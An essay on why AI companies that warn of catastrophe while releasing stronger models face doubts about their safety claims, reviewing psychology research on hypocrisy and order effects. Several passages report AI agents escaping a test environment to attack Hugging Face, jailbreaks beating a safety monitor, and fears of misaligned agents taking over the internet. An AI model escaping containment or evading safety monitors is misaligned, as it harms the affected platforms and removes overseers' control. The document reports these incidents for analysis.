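# How the gap between AI companies' risk warnings and their conduct affects belief in their safety claims

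## Warnings, safety claims and conduct: what is being compared

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn that such systems could do catastrophic harm. The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three companies have continued to release stronger models.

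An observer who notices the mismatch can conclude that the danger is exaggerated, or that the companies are unfit to handle it. Whether people believe a company's warnings about AI is separate from whether they believe its claims about its own safeguards. Someone can even doubt the safeguards because they believe the warnings. The two questions to answer are therefore when people become more or less likely to believe warnings, and what would make safety claims believable.

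### Three kinds of statement

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 provides an example of each kind. The model writes software and can work through long tasks by itself.

A **danger claim** is a company's statement that AI, including its own, could cause serious harm. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, OpenAI for the first time treated a model as "High" capability in cybersecurity. On OpenAI's scale, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. In a post on X reported by Fortune (2026), Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for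 cybersecurity" without mentioning this uncertainty.

A **safety claim** is a company's statement that its models, safeguards or conduct are safe enough. OpenAI made one in the same system card when it said its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the cyber risk. These safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, an automated monitor that screens conversations, account bans, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. OpenAI also reported that testers spent 1,375 hours trying to beat the monitor and found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that got forbidden output on all six test requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about ten hours to build one. OpenAI decided that these findings did not rule out release, given the other layers of defence. "Safe enough" is therefore a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and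 an outsider can accept every fact in the card but disagree with that judgement.

A **safety commitment** is a promise about future conduct, such as testing before release or pausing under set conditions. In the current version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy models it rates High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". An earlier promise by Anthropic also covered training. When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that the policy implicitly required a temporary pause in training more powerful models if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government the same year, refers more plainly to "our commitment to pause".

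The announcement also called the commitments a "current best guess" that Anthropic expected to revise, and the company has since revised them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and by April 2026 the policy had reached *Version 3.1* (2026). The commitments are still promises, but because Anthropic can revise them, a listener has to work out how much of them will remain when the conditions they describe arise.

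### Why a release can break a promise and leave the warning intact

When an AI company warns that its model is dangerous, facts about the model determine whether the warning is true, and a decision to release the model does not change what it can do. The company's conduct does determine whether it keeps a commitment, such as "We will not release it until the safeguards are ready."

OpenAI's rule bars it from deploying a model rated High until the safeguards are sufficient. It could release a harmless model with no safeguards without breaking this rule. Anyone who accuses OpenAI of breaking it must therefore accept that the model is dangerous, or at least that it is rated High.

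*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework. According to the Midas Project, the High rating for cyber capability triggered further safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It said it believed the model lacked this autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity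 in the documents.

Neither side disputed the High rating, and the watchdog's case depended on it. The dispute also matters legally because California's SB 53 law, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

A company can also be accused of breaking a safety commitment when nobody has called the model in question dangerous. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter saying that Google DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information and so had broken commitments it signed at an international summit in 2024 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A year later the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026,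 *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Both complaints are about missing documents, so if the accusers read the promises correctly, the companies broke them even if the models were harmless.

Conduct can still bear on a danger claim, but only indirectly, through what it suggests about the speaker's beliefs. A listener may reason that the people who know a model best release it, so they cannot really believe the warning, and the warning is therefore probably false. This assumes that anyone who believed the warning would stop. Amodei (2026) rejects that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it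 ever came to believe otherwise.

Someone who accepts those reasons will find no contradiction between the warning and the work. But the defence depends on trusting two further statements. "It is possible to build AI safely" is itself a kind of safety claim, and "we would stop" is a commitment, though that sentence gives no test for when to stop. The defence therefore doesn't resolve the apparent contradiction for a listener who doubts Anthropic on both counts.

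### Belief, trust and hypocrisy

**Credibility** is the degree to which an audience believes a particular claim. Trust is broader, a general expectation that the speaker is honest and competent. The two often move together, but an audience can believe one of a company's claims and reject another, as a lawsuit against OpenAI shows. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, accepts that the models were dangerous and alleges that OpenAI knew this. But it rejects OpenAI's alleged assurance that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI's alleged knowledge of the danger makes the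 alleged lapse look worse. A court would have to decide whether the allegations are true.

Believing a warning about AI can be a reason to trust its author less. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei listed AI companies among the risks, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one, and wrote that their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported. A reader who agrees with him has reason to watch Anthropic more closely.

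Trust matters most when the audience cannot check a claim. A September 2026 edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that the large laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress that no one else can see. Their safety claims are also hard for outsiders to check. A company can write "our safeguards suffice" just as easily whether or not they do, which makes the statement **cheap talk**. A **costly signal** is an act that is worthwhile only, or mainly, for a sender that has the quality it advertises. A **commitment device** is an arrangement made in advance that makes a promise harder to break, penalizes breaking it, or makes a breach easier to detect. Amodei proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he undertook to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic so that they could report incidents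 and verify whether the company follows its own safety practices.

A **word-deed gap** is an observable mismatch between what a company says and what it does. **Perceived hypocrisy** is an audience's judgment that an actor claims to be something it is not. A gap does not always lead to that judgment, because people may attribute a late safety report to carelessness. People can also perceive hypocrisy when a company has broken no promise. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions, but it clearly did not promise not to build AI. Yet the Axios columnists wrote that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed the technology up, "critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

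Critics who call a company's warning marketing think it exaggerates the danger, while those who call the company hypocritical may think the danger is real but the company's concern is insincere. Researchers who asked only whether people trust AI companies could not tell these two groups apart.

People can also learn about a company's statements and its conflicting conduct in different orders. The order is **statement-first** for someone who read Anthropic's promise to pause in 2023 and learned years later of conduct that seemed to conflict with it. It is **conduct-first** for a programmer who knew about OpenAI's releases before hearing of its safety promises. Marketing researchers call the first order "proactive" and the second "reactive".

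### Who warns and who does not

Industry leaders disagree about these dangers. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed the 2023 extinction statement, but *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), the announcement, noted that none from Meta did. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in April 2024 that nothing he or his competitors would work on in the following year came close to posing existential risks. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement, but within weeks its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI.

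Individual employees also warn about AI. In September 2026, according to Axios, researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put his personal odds of that happening within a decade at more than 10 percent. These are the views of individuals and not danger claims by Anthropic, though a casual reader may not make that distinction.

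The differences matter because a company can seem to contradict a warning only if it has given one. Nvidia sells the chips that much of this work runs on, but its chief executive's remarks contain little that those sales could contradict. The companies that warn most face the strongest accusations of hypocrisy, whether or not they behave worse than companies that say less.

### Warnings and releases since 2023

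Since 2023 the warnings have become more specific as the products have become stronger. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported in May 2023 that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed a sentence about a risk that "might one day" arrive. By June 2026 Amodei was writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had shown the cyber risk to be real, that biological risks might soon follow, and that government should have the power to block unsafe models. That same month, Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated slowdown or pause, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). An attack on Hugging Face followed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in the weeks afterwards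 OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several, and more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if needed. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of similarly misaligned but more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Releases continued through these months, and in November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Warnings and products have strengthened together partly because of how the companies work. OpenAI, for example, tests its models for dangerous abilities before launch and publishes the results on release day, so a stronger model tends to arrive with a stronger warning.

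## Why people condemn a mismatch between words and deeds

People tend to judge a misdeed more harshly when the person who commits it has spoken out against it. A driver who speeds after lecturing colleagues about road safety looks worse than one who just speeds. Psychologists call the extra blame a hypocrisy penalty. Jordan and Sommers (2022) reviewed the research in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?* and concluded that hypocrites can trigger the penalty but do not always.

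An AI company that warns about AI while building it will always offend people who object to inconsistency itself. If people object to deception instead, the company may avoid condemnation by being frank about the tension between its warnings and its work.

### Condemnation as a false signal

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people object to hypocrisy because it is deceptive. Suppose a woman tells a friend that downloading music illegally is wrong, and later downloads some herself. The friend infers from the remark that the woman doesn't do this, so the remark alone improves her reputation. When the friend finds out about the download, the friend blames the woman for the false impression as well as the download. If she had said nothing about illegal downloading, the friend would blame her only for the download.

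The researchers tested this account in five studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the first, 619 participants read four scenarios, including one about doping on a track team and one about cheating in a take-home chemistry exam. Sometimes the character they were rating condemned the offence, and sometimes participants also learned how that character behaved. Condemnation improved the ratings only when participants knew nothing about the character's own conduct, so people seem to use moral talk as a substitute for evidence about behaviour. In the second study, condemning an offence improved a character's reputation more than directly saying that he or she did not commit it.

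The third study compared hypocrites with liars. All the characters committed a minor offence, such as the illegal download. Some had condemned it beforehand, some had denied doing it, and some had said nothing. On average, the 451 participants rated the hypocrites at 32 points, the liars at 36 and those who had said nothing at 45. The gap between hypocrites and liars is the weakest of these results. A replication with 338 people again found lower ratings for both groups than for those who had said nothing, but no reliable difference between hypocrites and liars. However, the replication was too small to reliably detect a difference of the original size.

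The fourth study, the most relevant to AI companies, introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behaviour and admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who committed the same offence and said nothing about it. The honest hypocrites' words and deeds still conflicted, which suggests that people don't object to the inconsistency itself. In the fifth study, the hypocrites confessed to a different offence, equally serious but unrelated to the one they had condemned, and participants did not forgive them. To help, a confession therefore has to correct the particular false impression that the condemnation created, rather than just make the person look humble.

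University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) describes a game-theory model by researchers Schaefer and Jeffers in which people can send true or false signals about morality. On their account, the purpose of blaming hypocrites is to maintain moral communication. If people could misuse talk of right and wrong without being punished, listeners would have little reason to heed it. The researchers add that knowing this purpose helps people tell a proper accusation of hypocrisy from one made for political advantage.

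### From inconsistency to hypocrisy

*From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on people and organisations, gives a broader account. An audience first judges whether the words and deeds conflict, and how badly. If it sees a conflict, it considers why. It responds with distrust and condemnation mainly when it concludes that the speaker was claiming an undeserved moral benefit, such as looking virtuous, feeling virtuous, being trusted, or having the right to tell others how to behave. A false signal is one way to get such a benefit, but on this account a person who deceives nobody can still be a hypocrite. For example, a mother who smoked cannabis in her youth may be sincere when she forbids it to her son, but he calls her a hypocrite because he doubts her right to forbid it.

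People often disagree about how much someone's conduct conflicts with their words. William Bennett, a former US education secretary who edited *The Book of Virtues*, gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His critics said he preached virtue and practised vice, while his defenders pointed out that he had never preached against gambling. The 2023 extinction statement can also be read narrowly or broadly. It does not mention whether to release a model, so a narrow reader will find no contradiction in a launch, while someone who reads it as a general call for caution will see one in every launch.

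How people interpret a mismatch depends partly on whom they already like. Effron and colleagues report that partisans see fewer contradictions in statements by their own party's politicians, and are also less likely to judge a contradiction as hypocrisy. Similarly, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* found a smaller penalty among strong supporters of climate policy. The content of the words matters too. In one experiment, graduate students imagined a thesis advisor who failed to help them. Her failure clearly lowered their view of how well she kept her word if she had claimed to have their interests at heart, but not if she had said she put her own interests first. A company that claims to care about humanity therefore invites closer scrutiny of its conduct than one that claims only to sell chips.

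People who see a mismatch may still excuse it by attributing it to an obstacle outside the speaker's control, a change of heart or a weak will. Effron and colleagues describe several circumstances that make an excuse easier or harder to accept. One is the order of events, since preaching after the misconduct can look like reform. Another is whether the speaker profited, because people grant someone more right to preach against a practice if he or she has suffered for it. In their example, a scientist who built a career on manipulating her data analyses now wants to condemn the habit. She will seem less hypocritical if she stresses the embarrassment and lost grants it brought her than if she still enjoys the prizes.

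Publicly supporting a principle can protect people when it is unclear whether they violated it, but count against them when the violation is blatant. Participants in another experiment read about a white executive who promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. When he privately said he thought Black people were unsuitable for management, a record of championing racial equality made him look more hypocritical, and those who saw him that way condemned him more. When he said that the two Black employees happened to be the weakest performers, the same record made participants condemn him less, apparently because they gave him the benefit of the doubt.

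Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and the penalty is smaller in some other places. *Hypocrisy and Culture* (Effron, Markus and colleagues, 2018) compared Americans with people in India, Japan and Indonesia. Participants condemned a misdeed more when it contradicted what the person had preached, but this increase was smaller among the Asian participants than among the Americans. In a further survey of employees from 46 nations, the more employees thought a manager's words and deeds diverged, the less they trusted that manager. This link was weaker in interdependent cultures, which define people by their relationships and roles, than in cultures that stress individual independence. The proposed explanation is that people in interdependent cultures more readily believe the preaching was meant to help others. For example, if an employee promotes safety rules that she ignores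 herself, they may be more likely to think she wants to keep her colleagues out of trouble than to think she wants to look good to her boss.

### Firm stances and surprise

Effron and colleagues' review also reports that leaders who abandon a position look more hypocritical if they first defended it on moral grounds than on practical ones. That fits the idea of an undeserved moral benefit, because a moral stance brings the speaker more credit than a practical one. Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty suspected that the cause was simply surprise at the change, because people expect moral positions to be firm.

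Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes experiments in which participants read about Cody, who opposed the death penalty either because it is wrong to execute prisoners or because executions cost too much. In both versions, he then voted for it. Participants rated Cody as more hypocritical when his objection was moral, but they had also thought that opinion harder to change and found the vote more surprising. The researchers then tested a story without a moral issue. Participants called a man who served vanilla ice cream at his party more hypocritical if he had championed chocolate strongly than if he had done so mildly. Returning to moral cases, the researchers made Cody's vote less surprising by telling participants that he had accidentally sat through an event where speakers made the moral case for capital punishment. Participants then judged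 the same vote less harshly.

Surprise is compatible with the false-signal account. A confident statement is a stronger signal of what the speaker will do, so the audience is more surprised when the speaker acts against it. Teeny also warns against treating surprise as a measure of guilt, because a politician who constantly contradicts himself will stop surprising people but will be no less hypocritical.

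### Admitting a failing and relaxing the standard

Even if firm statements raise the penalty for breaking them, experiments on lying suggest that making looser ones can be worse. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, compared people who take an absolute stance ("It is never okay to lie") with people who take a flexible one ("It is sometimes okay to lie"). The flexible stance is more realistic, since only 8 percent of the 130 people they asked in Chicago parks said that lying is never okay.

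In the first study, 1,021 participants read an interview with a fictional candidate for local office, then learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from. They rated him more hypocritical if he had taken an absolute stance against lying than if he had taken a flexible one (5.38 against 4.75 on a seven-point scale), but they also thought him more moral and were more willing to vote for him (3.01 against 2.36). The flexible stance made participants expect him to be less honest in future, which lowered their moral judgment of him over four times as much as the reduction in perceived hypocrisy raised it.

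A second study, with 564 participants, added a candidate who took no position on lying, and measured opinions before and after the lie came out. The figures are average willingness to vote for the candidate, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Candidate's stance | Before the lie came out | After the lie came out |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is never okay | 4.80 | 3.05 |
| Lying is sometimes okay | 2.41 | 1.86 |
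| No stance | 4.72 | 3.24 |

The absolutist candidate lost the most support when the lie was revealed, so participants did punish hypocrisy. He still finished well ahead of the flexible candidate, who had lost his support as soon as he stated his view on lying. The absolute stance brought no clear electoral advantage over silence, before or after the lie. In later studies, Huppert and colleagues tested a middle position, that lying is "rarely" okay. Speakers who took it still seemed hypocritical, but it hurt them less than the flexible stance because people still expected them to be fairly honest.

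Candour about one's own conduct brought a larger penalty here, whereas it removed the penalty in the study of honest hypocrites. The most likely explanation is that the two groups were candid about different things. An honest hypocrite says that the behaviour is wrong and admits that he sometimes does it, while the flexible candidate changes the standard so that his behaviour meets it. Listeners therefore have some reason to hope that the honest hypocrite will improve, but very little to hope that the flexible candidate will.

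Schwartz and Inbar (2023), in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, provide evidence for that explanation. They described people with ordinary bad habits, such as "Sam often speeds while driving", and varied whether Sam thought speeding was wrong. In three studies, participants rated Sam's character higher if he thought speeding was wrong, and lower if he didn't, than if they didn't know his opinion. The effects were modest, mostly about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. They arose because participants inferred that a person who disapproves of his own habit does not truly want it. Sam's belief that speeding was wrong also made the act itself look slightly worse, apparently because people think no one should act against their own moral beliefs.

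Participants rated Sam more favourably than a speeder whose views were unknown, but they rated the honest hypocrites only as favourably as people who had said nothing. Schwartz and Inbar attribute the difference to public condemnation. Sam only held an opinion about his own driving, while the honest hypocrites criticised others for what they did themselves, which participants may have thought unfair.

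Many people also call someone a hypocrite even when he is open about the contradiction. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2012), in *Hypocrisy*, asked 959 students to say yes or no to whether various characters were hypocritical. In the four scenarios where the character was open about the contradiction, between 39 and 73 percent said yes. The lowest figure was for a teacher who smoked and told his students not to, and the highest was for a woman who said premarital sex was wrong but openly had it. When the characters lied about their conduct, between 69 and 97 percent said yes. These results are compatible with those of Jordan and colleagues, who asked how much people liked and trusted the honest hypocrites, because someone can call a smoking teacher a hypocrite without thinking much the worse of him.

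### When credibility may make things worse

A good reputation may increase the blame a speaker receives for failing to live up to their words. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people's moral outrage at hypocrites depended on how competent the hypocrites seemed, even when the competence was in a field unrelated to the hypocritical act. They named this the "Calculating Hypocrites Effect", which suggests that people find it hard to excuse a capable person's contradiction as a blunder. The study was about individuals, but people may react similarly to a company they consider credible.

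The false-signal account gives a reason to expect harsher reactions from people who believed a firm than from people who never did. Believers gave the firm credit it turned out not to deserve, and may have bought its products or defended it to friends, so they have more to take back when its conduct disappoints them. Reactions can also extend beyond the firm's morals: *Consumer Response to Corporate Hypocrisy From the Perspective of Expectation Confirmation Theory* lists anger, contempt and lower ratings of the firm's competence among the responses that earlier studies recorded.

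### A company that says it builds what it fears

An AI company that warns of catastrophe while openly building the technology is not hiding what it does. On the false-signal account, it should therefore escape the extra penalty, and people should judge it about as they judge a company that builds the same systems without issuing warnings. Honest hypocrites were judged no better than people who kept quiet, so frankness alone gives Anthropic or OpenAI no clear advantage over a firm whose chief executive calls the danger overblown.

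The protection also covers only what the company has admitted, as the failed confessions in the fifth study show. A company that says "We are building something dangerous" has not told the public that a safety report will be missing or that the controls on a test will be weaker than it said. The warning may even have suggested the opposite, since people expect someone who talks about a danger to take unusual care with it. The experiments thus predict that people will react fairly mildly to a company building dangerous AI but severely to its lapses in care, especially concealed ones. Pleading ignorance would be least plausible for an expert company that audiences had believed.

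It is harder to predict how much of the sympathy shown to Sam an AI company would receive. He got credit because people assumed he would rather not speed. A company can try to be seen the same way by saying that it would prefer to go slower but that competitors leave it no choice. This is difficult to believe because the company sells what it warns about, so it resembles the scientist who keeps her prizes more than the one who lost her grants. Even if people do believe it, the act may still look worse, because a builder who thinks the technology could kill people has less excuse than one who thinks it harmless.

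The leading companies do not say that building AI is wrong. Amodei argues that stopping would be undesirable and that a careful developer can build the technology safely. That is closer to "sometimes okay" than to a confession, and the candidate who said lying was sometimes okay did badly even before he had done anything. A listener could take Amodei's argument as a forecast that Anthropic will find further risks acceptable. One reason to discount the parallel is that a politician who says lying is sometimes okay casts doubt on everything else he says. A company that accepts some risk in exchange for some benefit does not undermine its own honesty in the same way, and many people accept such trade-offs in medicine or aviation. Huppert and colleagues chose to study honesty partly because so many people privately hold flexible views about it, and their result may not carry over to a subject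 on which flexibility is publicly respectable.

The same tension affects the wording of safety commitments. A flat promise to pause under certain conditions leads people to expect a pause, and the surprise findings suggest that breaking it would look especially hypocritical. Anthropic called its 2023 commitments a "current best guess", which signaled that they might change and should soften the reaction to later revisions. But the phrase may also have led readers to expect less. The "rarely okay" result suggests that a demanding rule with narrow exceptions stated in advance could be a compromise, though an experiment about lying is only limited evidence about safety commitments.

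All these findings concern what people think of the speaker, so they bear more directly on safety claims, which outsiders often have to take on trust, than on whether people believe the warning. The research on advice is mixed. In one study that Effron and colleagues cite, overweight people preferred health advice from doctors who rarely exercised, perhaps because such doctors seemed less judgmental. But people tend to ignore an adviser who tells them to "do as I say, not as I've done" unless the adviser has suffered for what they did.

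People can also accuse a speaker of hypocrisy after they have decided not to believe the message. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people mostly make this charge when a message threatens them and they want a reason to reject it. A warning about AI could threaten someone whose job or investments depend on the technology, and the company's conduct would give that person a reason to dismiss the warning.

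## Does it matter whether the statement or the conduct comes first?

People usually judge a mismatch between statement and conduct more harshly when the statement comes first. Jamie Barden, Derek Rucker and Richard Petty showed this in three studies published in 2005. In one, participants read about a student who promoted safe sex on campus radio but did not always practise it. They thought the student more hypocritical if the lapse came after the broadcast than if it came before. The likely reason, according to a review by Effron and colleagues, is that participants inferred the student had "turned over a new leaf" when the broadcast came second.

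The pattern held for statements about healthy living as well as safe sex. It also held when the speaker argued against safe sex, so speakers apparently don't have to renounce bad behaviour to benefit. An apparent change of mind may be enough to make the earlier behaviour look out of date.

This explanation rests on a mediation analysis, which tested whether the order of events changed participants' beliefs about whether the speaker had reformed, and whether those beliefs tracked their ratings of hypocrisy. Such an analysis cannot prove that the beliefs caused the ratings. The false-signal account predicts the same result for a different reason, since someone whose lapse is already known misleads nobody by condemning it afterwards.

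### How long a change of heart protects the speaker

A speaker who seems to have reformed and then repeats the offence looks worse than one who never said anything. Choi (2022), in *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, ran two online experiments, with 242 and 250 participants, about a company chairman who approves a profitable project that will harm the environment. In some versions he tells his committee that he feels guilty, in others that he is ashamed, and in others he expresses no feeling. Some participants then read that he made a similar decision two weeks later. In the first experiment, these participants rated the guilty chairman's hypocrisy at 6.65 out of 7, the ashamed one's at 6.21, and that of the one who expressed no feeling at only 3.56. The second experiment produced a similar pattern.

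Participants had taken the chairman's remorse as a sign that he would act differently. In the second experiment, 62 percent of those who read only about the first project expected a chairman who wanted to apologise to reject such a project next time. About 80 percent expected this of a chairman who called himself a terrible person, but only 28 percent expected it of one who said nothing. Yet remorse did not reliably make him look less hypocritical, even before he repeated the decision, and repeating it made him look much more hypocritical.

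An AI company would be in a similar position if it launched a model, admitted that its testing was inadequate and then launched the next model in the same way. Because these companies release models repeatedly, a statement made after one launch also comes before another.

In all these stories, participants learned of the events in the order they happened. In real life, someone may use a chatbot for a year and then read that its maker had promised, before launch, to test it more thoroughly than it did. She learned of the conduct first, but she cannot conclude that the company has reformed, because the promise came before the conduct. If the change-of-heart explanation is right, she should judge the company about as severely as someone who knew of the promise all along.

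### When the speaker is a company

Effron and colleagues note that people treat organisations as if they had many of the mental capacities of individuals, so the order of events should matter for companies too. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) tested this in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, three studies of firms whose reported behaviour contradicted their stated standards of social responsibility. In the first study, participants perceived more hypocrisy when the firm stated its standard before the conduct than after it. But the contradiction increased perceived hypocrisy in both orders, so a firm that responds to bad publicity by announcing high standards can seem more hypocritical as a result.

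The study also found that participants who perceived hypocrisy were less likely to believe that the firm was socially responsible, which in turn worsened their attitude towards it. Belief in the firm's responsibility is the study's closest counterpart to belief in an AI company's safety claims, since both concern whether a company behaves as well as it says it does. Like the experiments on individuals, the study measured opinions of the speaker, not whether participants came to see the social problem itself as less serious.

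In these studies the statement and the conduct always concerned the same issue. *How Temporal Order of Inconsistent CSR Information Affects Consumer Perceptions?* (2021) reports an experiment that varied whether they did (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility). Company H, an invented clothing retailer, announced a commitment to protect the environment by recycling textiles. Some participants read that it burned unsold clothes, and others that it paid workers less than the minimum wage. The bad news came two weeks before or after the announcement. The figures are average ratings of the company's hypocrisy on a scale from 1 to 7.

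| Bad news about Company H | Commitment came first | Bad news came first |
|---|---|---|
| It burned unsold clothes (same issue) | 5.61 | 4.66 |
| It underpaid workers (different issue) | 4.52 | 4.84 |

Order made a clear difference only when the bad news concerned the same issue as the company's commitment. The researchers had expected participants to be especially suspicious of a company that answered a wage scandal with an environmental programme, but the difference in the bottom row was too small to be reliable.

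This pattern is evidence against a simpler explanation of the order effect, that people give most weight to whatever they heard last. If that alone explained the effect, ending on bad news should have hurt Company H whichever issue the news concerned.

The experiment had 239 participants, mostly aged 20 to 39, recruited by a Chinese online survey company. The difference of almost one point in hypocrisy scores suggests that the order effect is not confined to Americans, who tend to penalise contradictions more than people in several Asian countries. But the hypocrisy scale, taken from the 2009 studies, includes an item on whether the company says and does "two different things". Participants could agree with that without condemning the company, so the scores partly measure whether they noticed the mismatch. Participants also reported more discomfort when the commitment came first, but one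 measure of discomfort was whether they felt fooled by the announcement, and people are unlikely to feel fooled by an announcement that comes after the bad news.

In two related experiments with 361 and 291 American consumers, Cen April Yue and colleagues found that the order of a company's good works and misconduct affected how hypocritical it seemed and how willing participants were to criticise it to others or protest against it, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. When misconduct followed good works in the same area, participants rated the company's hypocrisy at roughly 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4 when the areas differed. An AI company that breaks a promise about safety testing should therefore look more hypocritical than one that makes the same promise and then loses a copyright case.

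How strongly the company was committed to its good works made almost no difference. In one comparison, participants scored a weakly committed company at 5.23 and a strongly committed one at 5.22. In the experiments on surprise, however, individuals who had held a position firmly looked worse when they abandoned it. Perhaps people expect a person with strong convictions to be more steadfast, but do not expect the same of a company that spends more on good works.

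Yue and colleagues also found that participants reacted more negatively to companies that did good and harm at the same time than to companies that did good after the harm, possibly because simultaneous events leave no time for a change of heart. AI companies often issue a warning and a release together. OpenAI, for example, published its "High" cyber rating on the day it launched the model. The comparison is loose because a risk rating is not a good deed, but a company that issues a warning at launch can hardly claim to have learned it from the launch.

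### Supporters, customers and strangers

The order of events affects some audiences more than others. In three experiments, *Order of Actions Mitigates Hypocrisy Judgments for Ingroup More than Outgroup Members* (Barden, Rucker and colleagues, 2014) had participants judge people who did or did not share their gender or political party. Making the statement after the misconduct reduced perceived hypocrisy more for members of a participant's own group, apparently because participants more readily believed that one of their own had changed for the better.

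According to Effron and colleagues, this leniency disappeared when the statement came before the conduct. A politician's supporters then saw hypocrisy just as opponents did, perhaps because the contradiction was too obvious to explain away. If AI companies inspire similar loyalty, their admirers and critics should agree more about a broken promise than about a promise made after a scandal, which admirers could see as reform and critics as public relations.

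Existing customers may react differently. Coleman, Peasley and Woodroof (2020), in *Examining Primacy and Recency Effects in Hypocritical CSR News*, studied how consumers responded over time to three kinds of ethical failure. People who had dealt with a firm many times reacted less badly to its failures because of their earlier good experiences. This is a primacy effect, in which early information shapes how people interpret later information. A strong reputation had the same effect, because people took it as a sign of how the firm would behave in future. The researchers concluded that firms should publicise their good works to existing customers before a failure, but to the general public after one.

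This advice fits poorly with the false-signal account, which implies that people who trusted a firm will react most harshly when it disappoints them. Their reaction may depend on why they trusted it. Regular customers can still rely on their own experience with the firm, while people who have only heard its promises have little left to go on once it breaks one.

Customers can't settle most questions about an AI company's safety by using its products. A programmer who has used Claude every day for a year has good evidence about the quality of its code, but almost none about whether Anthropic would pause training when its policy required it. The general goodwill created by a good product may still make the programmer more likely to believe Anthropic's safety claim, even though it provides little evidence that the claim is true.

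### Vague wording and advance warning

Companies can also change how they phrase a standard. In their second study, Wagner and colleagues varied how abstract the firm's policy statement was and found that the wording could reduce the risk of stating the policy before the conduct and make stating it afterwards more effective.

The best wording for a statement may depend on whether it comes before or after the conduct. A company that speaks first might prefer "We take safety seriously" to "We will publish test results on the day of release", because outsiders can easily tell if it breaks the more specific promise. After a scandal, a company has to persuade people that something will change, and a general statement gives them little reason to think so. Vagueness can also backfire, because hostile listeners can find more conduct that conflicts with a broad principle than with a narrow rule.

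A safety commitment gives the public little reason to feel safer if it is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has broken it. The wording that best protects a company from accusations of hypocrisy may therefore be the least useful to people who want to know what the company will do.

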